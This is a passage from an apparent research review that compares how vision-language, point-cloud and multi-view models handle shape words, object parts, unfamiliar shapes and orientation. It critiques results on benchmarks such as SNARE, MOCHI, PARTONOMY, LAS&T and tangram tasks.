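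VLG scored 79.0% on SNARE's test set, with 86.0% on visual phrases and 71.7% on blindfolded ones. Guessing gives 50%, and the unanimous human score is 91.2%. VLG beat LAGOR, the best earlier model on the leaderboard, by 1.7 points on visual phrases and 2.3 on blindfolded ones. It beat eight-view MATCH by 2.1 and 3.0 points, and this comparison is fairer because LAGOR gets only two views.

Corona and colleagues take the larger gain on blindfolded phrases as a sign that 3D information helps most with geometry. But blindfolded phrases left more room for improvement. VLG closed 22% of the gap between MATCH and people on visual phrases and 15% on blindfolded ones. The two gains also differ by less than a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

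The versions of VLG with parts replaced or removed provide better evidence. In one of them, Corona and colleagues replaced the 3D pieces with features from VGG16, the ordinary image network that LegoFormer uses to process its pictures. These are validation scores, averaged over three training runs:

| | Visual | Blindfolded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH, as Corona and colleagues trained it | 90.6% | 75.7% | 83.2% |
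| VLG with image features instead of 3D pieces | 91.4% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| VLG with max-pooling instead of the transformer | 91.1% | 77.9% | 84.6% |
| VLG in full | 91.2% | 78.4% | 84.9% |
| VLG without CLIP's image vectors | 71.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The 3D pieces added 1.9 points on blindfolded phrases and nothing on visual ones, as one would expect if the gain came from geometry. The author's own Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for this gain, so the effect is probably real but small. The transformer added only 0.5 points on blindfolded phrases, so letting each word attend to particular pieces made little difference.

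Without CLIP's image vectors, VLG had only the voxel map, which contains no colour or texture. It still got 71.0% of the visual phrases right, a higher score than it got on the blindfolded phrases. Many visual phrases must therefore also contain clues to shape, perhaps in names such as "armchair".

The improvement is similar to the one in ShapeGlot, where point clouds raised the accuracy of image-based listeners by about 2 points. MAGiC later reached 81.7% on SNARE's test set without any 3D input, so a better way of combining the pictures helped more than VLG's reconstruction did.

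### Language models that take in points

Other researchers give a language model the 3D data itself, usually as a point cloud in which each point has three coordinates and often a colour. *An overview of 3D Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the common design, which resembles LLaVA's but has a 3D encoder in place of the image encoder. PointLLM and ShapeLLM are well-known examples.

Point-cloud input should help a model find the mug with the wide handle. If the points cover the whole surface, they include the handle, and its width can be calculated from their coordinates. The model still has to learn which coordinates count as "wide", which requires descriptions that mention such features. PointLLM's 3D input is new, but the text it learned from came largely from existing models. Cap3D, a captioning system that uses pretrained models, generated 660,000 short descriptions, and GPT-4 wrote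 70,000 longer samples.

Paul, Patterson and Bouguila (2026), in *Point Cloud as a Foreign Language for Multi-modal Large Language Model*, dropped the pretrained 3D encoder. Their model, SAGE, picks 512 points spread across the object and groups each with its 81 nearest neighbours. It turns each group into a vector $h_i$ and replaces that vector with the closest entry $e_k$ in a learned codebook of 8,192 vectors:

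$$q(h_i)=\arg\min_k \|h_i-e_k\|^2$$

Each small patch of surface thus becomes something like a word from a fixed vocabulary. The language model takes in these "words" together with the question.

The table gives SAGE's scores for describing and naming objects, with the smaller version of each model (7 billion parameters) before the larger one (13 billion). GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 how closely each answer matched a reference. Paul and colleagues list no human score, and free-text answers have no fixed chance level.

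| | Captioning | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, from images | 46.71 / 38.28 | 50.00 / 51.75 |
| PointLLM | 44.85 / 48.15 | 53.00 / 54.00 |
| ShapeLLM | 46.92 / 48.94 | 54.50 / 54.00 |
| SAGE | 50.98 / 52.87 | 57.11 / 58.48 |

SAGE leads LLaVA by about 7 points on classification, but LLaVA dates from 2023, so this says little about current image models.

Knowing the category and colour is enough for much of this test. The classification prompts are "What is this?" and "This is an object of", and the references include "A black insect". In the scoring examples given to GPT-4, "This is a bathtub" gets 80 out of 100 when the reference is "This is a dirty bathtub". A model has to use some geometry to recognise an insect from points, but it doesn't need words for the shape of its legs. The captioning prompt is for a detailed description, but one of its references is just "A white fish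 with orange/red spots".

This also makes it hard to judge whether SAGE's codebook is a good idea. *Unleashing the Value of Raw Point Clouds for 3D Understanding with LLMs* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the codebook may erase subtle differences in geometry, since it can give two slightly different patches the same code. Paul and colleagues found that the codebook raised the captions' similarity to the references from 47.67 to 50.11. Both claims could be right, because a caption about a white fish doesn't depend on subtle geometry.

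Chen and colleagues' own model, PointTool, leaves the patch vectors unchanged and can call programs that crop, count or measure parts of the point cloud. They also measured the share of attention from text that goes to the points. This share stays low in PointLLM after the earliest layers, but rises above 70% in the last layer of PointTool. PointLLM may therefore make little use of its 3D input, though attention is only an indirect sign of what affects an answer.

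### Comparing several objects

Choosing between two mugs requires a comparison, and most point-cloud models take one object at a time. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Object*, extended PointLLM to two or three objects. Their model, Multi-3DLLM, encodes each object separately and then passes the patch vectors $Z$ of all the objects through a small transformer $F$:

$$\hat{Z}=(1-\gamma)Z+\gamma F(Z)$$

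Training starts with $\gamma$ near 0, so the model begins with PointLLM's vectors and gradually mixes in information from the other objects. As in MAGiC, the details of one object can affect how the model represents another.

Ide and colleagues tested it on three sets of tasks. MO3D has questions about groups of objects from Objaverse. Some questions refer to an object by its position in the list, some require a comparison, and some need a yes-or-no answer about the whole group. In Shape Mating, the model receives three parts and has to identify which two fit together, if any. Change Captioning uses phrases from ShapeTalk. In its yes-or-no version, the model receives an object before and after an edit and has to determine whether the edit matches an instruction such as "thicken the legs".

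| | MO3D, by position | MO3D, comparing | MO3D, yes or no | Shape Mating | Edit matches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| LLaVA-7B, one image per object | 25.8% | 11.7% | 61.1% | 20.4% | 48.2% |
| Molmo-7B, one image per object | 16.5% | 10.5% | 61.8% | 20.7% | 27.8% |
| PointLLM-7B | 15.6% | 4.2% | 66.0% | 21.4% | 42.7% |
| ShapeLLM-7B | 22.6% | 11.2% | 49.8% | 17.5% | 47.2% |
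| Vicuna-7B, captions only | 52.0% | 28.9% | 70.5% | – | – |
| Multi-3DLLM | 56.3% | 33.8% | 81.7% | 37.1% | 51.2% |

None of these tasks has a human score. For MO3D, three people checked 500 questions with their answers, and all three agreed on 81.0% of them.

Multi-3DLLM scores far higher than LLaVA and Molmo, two models that use images, but only Multi-3DLLM was trained on these tasks, with about 150,000 examples. Giving the image models a second view of each object, from the opposite side, didn't help much, and it lowered both models' scores on comparisons. The results show that older image models do badly on these tasks without training, but they don't show that images contain too little information.

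Vicuna, the language model inside Multi-3DLLM, came within 5 points of Multi-3DLLM on both kinds of open question when given only a caption of each object, with no 3D data or pictures. A model can therefore answer much of MO3D without using geometry. This isn't surprising, since GPT-4 wrote the questions from the same captions, along with rendered pictures. Only 30% of the questions are about geometry or structure, and the rest cover topics like material, function and style.

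Ide and colleagues conclude that Multi-3DLLM's remaining lead comes from its use of 3D geometry. But Multi-3DLLM was also trained on about 63,000 MO3D questions, and they mention no such training for Vicuna. A fair test would train a captions-only model on the same questions.

Shape Mating does need geometry, because the name of the object doesn't determine which parts fit. A program made the parts by cutting objects in two along a flat, wavy or stepped surface. Multi-3DLLM scored 37.1%, which is clearly above the 25% expected from guessing but still low. When Ide and colleagues averaged each object's patches before letting the objects interact, the score fell to 25.0%. Averaging removes local details, including the edges that have to fit together.

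Another version, which skipped the first training stage on general captions, scored 66.6% on Shape Mating, but its score on MO3D's position questions dropped to 47.6%. Ide and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts specific to the task. However, its training also adjusted the 3D encoder, which stayed frozen in the standard version. Alternatively, then, the frozen encoder may have lost some of the detail that the task requires.

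Multi-3DLLM also did better than chance on scans of real objects, though its accuracy depended on the scans. Without training on them, it scored 29.0% on one collection and 36.3% on another with denser points. After training on 5,000 examples, it reached 48.0% and 62.0%. LLaVA, again without training, stayed near 25%.

The edit-checking task comes closest to testing shape words, because it requires connecting "thicken the legs" with a change in geometry. Multi-3DLLM scored 51.2%, practically the same as guessing, even after training on this kind of task. The wrong candidates are deliberately hard, since each is another edit of the same object. Some may also satisfy the instruction, because nobody seems to have checked whether, for example, a chair edited to have a thicker seat also has thicker legs. That would lower the best possible score, but probably not to near 50%.

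When the task was to describe an edit instead of checking one, Multi-3DLLM scored 51.0% and no baseline scored above 9.3%. Another language model rated how many of the changes each description got right. The result suggests that Multi-3DLLM has some ability to describe differences in shape, but this is hard to reconcile with its failure at checking edits. Multi-3DLLM may have learned which edits people usually ask for. If most chairs in the data get thinner legs or a taller back, naming those changes will often raise the score. Testing it on randomly paired objects would show how much of the score comes from naming common edits.

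A fairer comparison between point clouds and images exists for whole rooms. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, derived text descriptions, video frames and point clouds from the same recordings and asked models where things were relative to each other. On average, point-cloud models scored at least 3 points higher than text and image models that had not been trained on the task, but image models trained on such questions scored about 8 points higher than the point-cloud models. The questions were about position rather than shape, so the result may not apply to questions about handles, but it shows why the comparison missing from Multi-3DLLM's tests matters.

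### A test of shape without words

All these models learn shape and language together, so it is hard to tell which of the two they lack. A test that needs no language can isolate shape. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called MOCHI. Each trial has three pictures, two of the same object from different sides (A and A′) and one of another object (B). The task is to find B. In a variant for people, participants see A and choose between A′ and B.

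MOCHI has more than 2,000 sets of three pictures from four sources:

- colour photographs of familiar objects and of abstract figures called greebles
- grey objects in front of unrelated backgrounds, such as a chair in the sky
- everyday objects without surface texture, where A and B are always of the same category
- abstract shapes that a program generated

Recognising the category often doesn't help, unlike in SAGE's classification test. If all three pictures show untextured chairs, a model has to compare the chairs themselves.

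More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. Results are scaled so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%, which makes them lower than ordinary accuracy. People averaged 78%. The best image model, DINOv2-Giant, which is trained on images without text, reached 44%, and the best of three sizes of CLIP reached 33%. CLIP's poor result matters for SNARE because it suggests that CLIP's image vectors are a weak basis for comparing shapes, even when no words are involved.

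People took longer on the trials that were hard for DINOv2. The MOCHI paper describes earlier experiments in which people did about as well as vision models when they saw such pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and better when they had time to move their eyes and compare details.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, February 2026) reported that VGGT, a multi-view vision model, was the first model to match people on this test. During training, VGGT gets several images of one scene and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each pixel is.

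### How VGGT's confidence becomes an answer

VGGT has no output for "this is the odd one out", so Bonnen and colleagues used its confidence in its own depth estimates. For a pixel with depth error $e$ and confidence $c$, the main part of the training loss is

$$L=c\,e-\alpha\log c$$

The first term makes it costly to be confident and wrong. The second makes it costly to have low confidence everywhere, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much this matters. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero:

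$$e-\frac{\alpha}{c}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac{\alpha}{e}$$

VGGT's confidence should halve when its expected error doubles. Two pictures of the same object help it estimate depth because it can match spots on the surface between them. Pictures of two different objects have no such spots in common, so its confidence should be lower.

Bonnen and colleagues turned this into an answer in three steps:

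1. They gave VGGT the pictures two at a time: A with A′, A with B, and A′ with B.
2. They averaged the confidence over the pixels of each pair.
3. They chose the picture whose two pairs had the lowest average confidence.

This amounts to finding the highest-scoring pair and choosing the picture left over. If A and A′ scored 5.0, A and B scored 3.0, and A′ and B scored 3.2, the averages would be 4.0 for A, 4.1 for A′ and 3.1 for B, so the answer would be B.

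VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2-Large 28.5%. If every trial were a choice among three pictures, these scores would equal ordinary accuracies of about 89%, 86% and 52%. VGGT matched people but did not beat them by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.11). It was not trained on the task or on any of the task's pictures.

The comparison with DINOv2-Large is especially useful because VGGT encodes its images with that same model, then adds 24 layers that learned to relate several views to each other. Those layers explain some of the gap, but part of it is due to the method. VGGT processed two pictures together, while DINOv2 encoded each one separately and the researchers compared the results by cosine similarity. In the 2024 study, a small classifier trained on similar trials scored 40% using DINOv2-Large's encodings, which is still about half the human score.

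Multi-view training doesn't guarantee human-level performance. Bonnen and colleagues tested three other multi-view models, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, and none reached it.

### Does VGGT find the same trials hard?

VGGT's confidence also predicts which trials people get wrong. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues calculated how much more confident VGGT was about the matching pair than about the other two. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. On average, people were right on 63.0% of trials in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

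For each trial, they found the earliest layer from which VGGT's answer was correct and stayed correct, this time by comparing the vectors for the pictures rather than using confidence. People responded more slowly on trials that VGGT solved in later layers. Average response times ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds and increased by about 31 milliseconds per layer, with a correlation of 0.80 across groups of trials.

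Correlations between group averages look stronger than correlations across single trials, because averaging removes most of the random variation. When Bonnen and colleagues controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was only 0.16. They also caution that people and VGGT may find the same trials difficult without solving them in the same way. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass.

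VGGT's training also differs from human experience in that it uses measured depth and camera positions in a shared coordinate system, which people never receive in that form. But for a robot, it matters more that the skill can be learned at all, and VGGT shows that a model can learn to match shapes from different sides without labels for objects or parts.

VGGT cannot connect this skill to words, because it neither takes in nor produces text. It might match a view of the mug from behind to a view of the same mug from the side, but nobody can ask it for the mug with the wide handle. Its confidence can show that two mugs differ without showing whether the handle or the body differs. A language model connected to VGGT would still have to learn which differences people call "wide", "curved" or "slatted", and the odd-one-out test cannot measure whether it has learned this.

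## Can current models recognise parts and unfamiliar shapes?

To choose between two chairs from a blindfolded phrase like "oval back and vertical legs", a model has to find the back and the legs and then judge their shape. If it picks the wrong chair, you can't tell from SNARE's score which step went wrong. Other researchers test the steps separately. Some ask models to mark a named part in a picture, and others ask them to match or name shapes, including shapes that don't look like any familiar object.

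### Learning where the legs are from a game

ShapeGlot's listeners did much worse when the part mentioned in the utterance was missing from the picture, so they had learned something about where parts are. In *PartGlot*, Koo, Huang and colleagues (2022) made locating parts the goal. Their listener learns from the same utterances but receives each chair as a set of small surface patches, which an algorithm cuts without any information about what a leg or a seat is.

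When the listener reads "thin legs", it gives each patch a weight that sets how much it relies on that patch. Relying on the wrong patches often makes it pick the wrong chair, so over many rounds it learns to give the highest weights for "legs" to the patches on the legs. The weights then also show where the part is.

PartGlot learned to find parts without any hand-made part labels. Koo and colleagues also show examples of a listener trained only on chairs marking the parts of tables and lamps. But ShapeGlot is an unusually good source for learning about parts, since most of its utterances mention one. Web captions are probably a much poorer source. PartGlot also starts from a 3D shape already divided into pieces, whereas most models have to find the edges of a part in a picture.

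### Marking parts in photographs

In *PARTONOMY*, Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that answer in words can also find parts in photographs. Their main test set has 1,068 images of 534 kinds of object, with 862 part names. Many of the objects are specialised, such as an agricultural plane with a spraying rig.

A model gets a question about an object's visible parts, chooses one of five lists of parts, and marks each part with a mask, the set of pixels the part covers. Some questions ask which parts the object shares with another kind of object, or which parts only it has. A program makes the wrong lists by adding, removing or swapping parts. It more often uses parts that commonly occur together, so a wrong list for a plane may add a row of windows but not an unrelated part such as an ice cream cone.

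The score is the overlap measure used in BOP-Refer, the shared area divided by the total area, applied to masks instead of boxes. Small position errors lower this score more for thin parts. A mask with the right shape but 3 pixels to one side scores 94% on a mug's body 100 pixels across and 54% on a handle 10 pixels across. Models would therefore score lower on parts than on whole objects even if they placed both equally well.

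The table shows the average overlap across all masks when a model has to identify an object's parts, and how often the model chooses the right list. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Blume and colleagues, who built PLUM, report no human score.

| | Overlap | Overlap after fine-tuning | Right list | Right list after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 5.9% | 33.6% | 21.9% | 30.7% |
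| PixelLM-13B | 6.8% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 16.5% |
| GLaMM | 5.3% | 36.6% | 48.6% | 30.1% |
| PLUM | 14.5% | 36.2% | 60.2% | 42.1% |

The scores before fine-tuning understate what these models can recognise. LISA, PixelLM and GLaMM draw a mask only after producing a special token, and they often fail to produce it, so the part gets no mask. Training them to draw masks had also damaged other abilities. On GQA, a test with ordinary questions about images, LISA scored 1.3%, compared with 51.3% for the LLaVA model it was built on. Fine-tuning on other images brought all four models to nearly the same mask overlap, so much of what they learned was probably how to respond.

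Fine-tuning also made three of the four worse at choosing the right list, so masks can evidently improve without better identification of the visible parts. Correct part names are also far from enough to produce good masks. Blume and colleagues gave them to two segmentation models, X-Decoder and SEEM, which mark whatever region a phrase describes, and the overlap between their masks and the correct ones was still only 11.5% and 13.5%.

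### Finding the mug before the handle

A model that is asked for a mug's handle will often mark the whole mug. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to models looking for a part in a single step, as if it were an object. Their method, from July 2026, divides the search into stages:

1. The model decides whether the phrase refers to an object or a part.
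2. For a part, it first draws a box around the whole object.
3. It draws a smaller box around the part and marks a point on it.
4. It reviews its answer and either keeps or corrects it.
5. SAM2, a separate segmentation model, turns the final box and point into a mask.

Mehrab and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, by trial and error, with rewards for each stage. One reward discourages boxes that are too large. For a predicted box $b$ and the correct box $g$, it is

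$$\frac{|b\cap g|}{|b|}-\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{|b|}{|g|}-1\right)\right)$$

A perfect box gets a reward of 1. A box around the whole mug, with ten times the area of the handle's box, gets 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Another reward requires the part's box to lie inside an object's box and be smaller than it.

The training data included 1,200 images with labelled parts from the InstructPart collection. The table gives the average overlap on two other collections, again without a human score. SAM3 is a segmentation model from late 2025 that takes short phrases directly.

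| | Parts, PascalPart | Parts, PartImageNet | Whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 13.8% | 29.9% | 83.5% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 27.4% | 45.6% | 86.7% |
| SAM3 | 33.1% | 53.9% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with the staged prompt, untrained | 12.8% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with the staged prompt, trained | 38.6% | 56.9% | 87.5% |

Training tripled the score on PascalPart, but much of the gain again came from a change in how the model responds. With this prompt, the untrained model scored only 36.9% on whole objects, whereas with a simpler prompt it finds 89.7% of them on RefCOCO, a standard set of referring expressions.

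Looking for the object first helped only modestly. On InstructPart's test images, the new method scored 70.3% when trained without either the object-first stage or the review. The object-first stage alone raised this to 74.0%, the review alone to 73.8%, and the two together to 75.6%. VisionReasoner, which is based on an older model, scored only 62.3% after training on the same part images. That is 8 points below the new method with neither stage, so the newer base model probably accounts for much of the gap.

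Giving the model an enlarged crop of its first answer before the review didn't help much either, raising its PascalPart score by half a point. Low resolution therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason it misses parts.

### Does it help to name the part?

Both tests of masks cover only fairly small models. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (Sattigeri, 2026) included larger ones in a September 2026 test. Eight models received a rendered picture of each of 19 jointed objects, such as a drawer, a camera and a pot with a lid, and chose which of five actions a robot should take. The correct action was "pull" for ten objects, "push" for eight and "lift" for one. In one version of the test the model chose which part to discuss, and in the other the prompt named the part.

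| | Model chooses the part | Prompt names the part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37% | 89% |
| Always "pull" | 53% | 53% |

Naming the part raised accuracy by 32 to 63 points. Pushing was the correct action for eight of the objects. Without the part's name, the eight models suggested pushing in only one of 64 cases. With the name, seven of the models got all eight objects right. Sattigeri lists no human score, but cites an earlier benchmark, ManipBench, in which people scored about 99% on robot manipulation tasks and 33 model variants averaged 39.6% on the tasks with jointed objects.

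Sattigeri concludes that finding the part is the bottleneck, but the open-ended question never specified what the robot was supposed to achieve. Given a picture of a camera, the models explained how to pick it up, which was marked wrong because the expected answer was about a button. Their answer was sensible given the vague question, and it doesn't show that they couldn't find the button.

A follow-up by the same author raises a different doubt. Sattigeri (2026), in *GroundBench*, gave three OpenAI models the part's name and its location separately. The location was a point and a box, written as coordinates in the prompt. These are the results for the same 19 objects, this time with eleven actions to choose from, so that a random choice would be right 9% of the time:

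| What the model receives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and object's name | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| The same, with the part's location | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| The same, with the part's name instead | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| The same, with both | 84% | 68% | 89% |
| Object's and part's names, no picture | 58% | 63% | 89% |
| Always the most common action | 53% | 53% | 53% |

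Models beat the constant answer only when they had the part's name, and in this set the name always determines the action. Every "slider_button" needs a push and every "hinge_door" needs a pull, so a model can answer without using the picture. GPT-5 did better with the names alone than with the names and the picture. But GPT-4o mini lost seven correct answers out of 19 when the picture was removed and it had only the name and location, so at least one model used the picture.

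The rows with a location are more informative about vision. All three models repeated the location almost exactly in their answers, yet none of them beat the constant answer. With the same coordinates but no picture, GPT-5 got 11 objects right instead of 10, and GPT-5 mini got 9 instead of 5. So the picture didn't help these two models work out what was at the location. Either they didn't recognise the part, or they copied the coordinates without using them to look. Showing the models an enlarged picture of the region would help show which explanation is right.

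Differences of a few objects mean little here. With a named part, GPT-5 got 18 of the 19 objects right in the original study but 13 in the follow-up, which used a longer list of actions and different wording. Twelve of the 19 boxes were also approximate.

Sattigeri also tested whether models follow the part's name or fall back on the object's usual action. In 74 cases, the prompt named a different part of the same object, and that part needed a different action. GPT-5 gave the new action 86% of the time and the original one 7% of the time. It failed all nine cases where the action changed from pushing to lifting. This shows that GPT-5 mostly responds to the words in the prompt, but not that it looks at the part, since the new name can also reveal the action.

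### Matching shapes that have no name

A model can also fail because it doesn't see the shape well enough, wherever the part is. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tests this with LAS&T, a large dataset of shapes and textures. Each question has four pictures, and the model has to pick which of the other three shows the same shape as the first. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

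The shapes come from three sources. For abstract 2D shapes, a program picks one colour channel of a photograph, applies a random brightness threshold and keeps a connected region. The result might be the outline of a shadow or a patch of rust. Familiar 2D shapes are outlines of people, cars, cats and other known objects. The 3D shapes are models from Objaverse, which also belong to known categories. The table gives accuracy when rotation, surface and background all change between pictures:

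| | Abstract 2D | Familiar 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Grok 2 | 77% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 61% | 63% | 75% |
| Average of 11 models | 67% | 78% | 76% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Eppel and colleagues were surprised that models do about as well in 3D as in 2D, or better, even though 3D rotation can hide parts of an object. They suggest this is because models have seen many real 3D scenes but few abstract flat shapes. Familiarity appears to be the main factor in their data. In the table's averages, which were calculated for this report, models score 9 points higher in 3D than on abstract 2D shapes, but no higher than on familiar 2D shapes. The rendered test has no matching set of abstract 3D shapes, so it can't show how models would do with an unfamiliar object seen from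 a new side.

The 3D test is also easier than it looks. If the first picture shows a chair and the others show a chair, a boat and a dog, a model can answer just by naming the objects. MOCHI's untextured chairs are a harder test of shape.

All eleven models did worse on abstract shapes than on familiar ones, but the abstract shapes' lack of names may not be the only reason. Eppel and colleagues describe the abstract outlines as more complex, and complex outlines are harder to make out against a busy background. When the shape and background were each a single colour, o4-mini scored 96% on abstract shapes and 99% on familiar ones, even though the shapes were still rotated. Much of its difficulty with abstract shapes therefore comes from texture. People and a small network that the researchers trained for the task had no trouble with the texture, so the outlines were visible despite it.

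### Are the models' descriptions good enough?

Models' explanations of their answers mention features such as "jagged edges" or "a narrow protrusion", or compare a shape to a house. To test how much such words convey, Eppel and colleagues had a model describe each of the four shapes separately. A second model then chose the match from the descriptions alone.

For the rotated and textured abstract shapes, GPT-4o scored 79% from the pictures and 77% from the descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher from the descriptions (68%) than from the pictures (58%). Eppel and colleagues take this to suggest that the models' internal representations contain little more about a shape than the words do.

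The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model may represent details that it doesn't use when comparing or describing pictures. Gemini's higher score from descriptions suggests that it doesn't use all the visual detail it can detect when it compares four shapes at once. Likewise, comparing CLIP's image vectors for similarity identified the right abstract shape only 40% of the time, but a network trained to extract shape from the same vectors reached 80%.

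The result shows that these models have usable words for shape. Rough descriptions are enough to choose among three random shapes, though they would be less useful for telling apart two mugs that differ only in the width of the handle. Many errors arose because a model used its words inconsistently, describing the same shape differently after it had been turned or covered with a new texture.

### Recognising objects from their outlines

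*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) removed colour, texture and background by turning objects into white silhouettes on black, at most 200 pixels long. It then asked 26 models to name them. The table compares the average accuracy of 16 open models on the original pictures and on the silhouettes. A random choice from the possible names would be right at most 5% of the time.

| | Possible names | Original picture | Silhouette |
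|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S (objects and animals) | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| DIS5K (intricate outlines) | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% |
| ThinObject5K (thin objects) | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| PASCAL VOC (common objects) | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Pokémon characters | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Baranwal and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that models rely on texture and don't understand geometry. But a silhouette also removes a lot of information about shape, including the edges inside the object and the shading that shows which surfaces curve. A mug with its handle pointing at the camera becomes a plain rectangle, so nobody could tell whether the handle is wide. The small drop for thin objects fits this explanation, because most of the shape of a comb or a pole is in its outline.

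Many silhouettes may also be impossible to name. Of the 200 bird species, 137 were not recognised by any model, but probably few people could tell them apart without their plumage. The only figure for human accuracy is about 70%, for dedicated fans naming Pokémon from the first generation of games, and Baranwal and colleagues describe no study that supports it. GPT-4.1 was not far behind, with 58.2% on that generation's silhouettes.

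The commercial models varied widely. Across all the Pokémon, GPT-4.1's score fell from 79.0% to 49.5% on silhouettes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 78.2% to 23.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed, going from 27.6% to 27.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best silhouette score, 53.1%, but this is hard to reconcile with its scores for single generations, which were 33.6% for the first and 18.4% for the last.

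Baranwal and colleagues call the failure architectural because open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters all did badly on the Pokémon silhouettes. This is unconvincing because some commercial models named about half of them. Naming a silhouette also takes knowledge of the character, and the open models lacked much of that, since even the best of them named only 13.4% of the Pokémon in full colour. When the open models guessed wrong on a silhouette, 79.2% of their answers were first-generation characters, which make up 19.6% of the set. They seem to default to famous names when they don't recognise a silhouette.

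### Describing figures that look like nothing in particular

Tangrams come closer to testing whether a model understands a referring expression for an unfamiliar shape. The model must connect a shape with words that have never been used to caption it, such as "lady facing right diamond head". Because the figures are flat, they can't show whether a model understands depth or recognises an object from another side.

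Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, took the first description of each figure from 991 rounds between human players and had six CLIP-type models choose the matching figure from 12 tangrams. Random guessing is right 8.3% of the time, and people are right 77 to 80% of the time. The best CLIP model scored 26.2%, and SigLIP-large, a similar model with a different training method, scored 39.5%. The comparison did not include models that answer in words.

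Bingham also built a system that searches the web for pictures matching the description, then compares them with each tangram using image-matching methods that predate modern neural networks. It did about as well as SigLIP-large. The comparison is uneven because only this system could search the web, but it suggests that part of the problem is linking a figurative phrase to a picture of what it describes.

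*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* reports that four open models that answer in words scored only slightly above chance (8.3%) when they had no earlier messages from the game. People who read the same messages did well from the start. With the game's history and the correct answers to earlier rounds, the models reached about 80%. This improvement may have little to do with shape, since a model can match "the skater" to figure C by reusing the earlier answer, without looking at the figure. Accuracy stayed low when the history left out all earlier messages about the figure in question.

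Models also give these figures less varied names than people do. In *SCENEGRAM* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025), ten people described one tangram as a crab, bowl, dog, seal, letter C or space ship, while LLaVA 72B called it a house seven times and a boat three times. A listener that interprets a shape in so few ways will struggle to identify it when the speaker calls it a crab.

The newest of these models have much less trouble recognising the flat shape itself. In *TangramPuzzle* (2026), models had to identify the outline that seven pieces form together. Three human experts got every question right on samples of 50. Gemini 3 Pro came close to a perfect score, while the weakest model stayed below 30%. The strongest models seem able to recognise a tangram's outline, but they have no score on the first descriptions that Bingham used.

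### Seeing, naming or locating?

A lack of vocabulary is the weakest explanation for the models' errors. In Sattigeri's first study, models that could answer freely described pressing for at least six of the eight buttons once they knew which part to discuss. GPT-4o's descriptions of abstract shapes were nearly as useful as the pictures. Models have more trouble applying a word consistently to what is in the picture, especially a relative word like "wide".

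Locating the part is the smaller models' clearest weakness, since some had the correct name and still marked the wrong pixels. It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models, because Claude's score for drawing boxes around whole objects in BOP-Refer rose sharply within a year, and its ability to mark parts may have improved too.

Models are also limited by how well they perceive shape, mainly when texture obscures the outline. Even o4-mini, the best model in LAS&T, failed to match one in six abstract shapes that people matched without error.

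Three tasks using the same two mugs would separate these causes. A model would first match each handle to another picture of it, without any words. It would then draw a box around each handle. Finally, it would see a close-up of both handles at the same scale and pick the wider one. A model that passed the first two tasks but failed the last would have a problem with the word "wide", or with the comparison the word requires.

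## Can current models tell how an object is turned?

Words like "wide" and "slatted" describe features that stay the same when an object turns, but other phrases describe how an object is turned or should be turned. To find "the chair facing away from the table", a robot has to know which side of a chair is its front. To turn a chair "a quarter to the left", it has to know whose left the speaker means.

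### Fronts and frames of reference

A chair has a front because people sit in it facing one way, and a car has one because it normally drives forwards. A ball has no front. A mug has a handle but no agreed front, so "the mug facing away" is unclear unless the speaker says the handle should point away.

Directions are also measured from a frame of reference, which can be the viewer, the object itself or something else in the scene. If a chair facing you makes a quarter turn to its own left, it ends up facing your right. "Clockwise" depends on the viewpoint too, since a turn that is clockwise from above is anticlockwise from below. A model can therefore see an object correctly and still give the wrong answer because it used the wrong frame.

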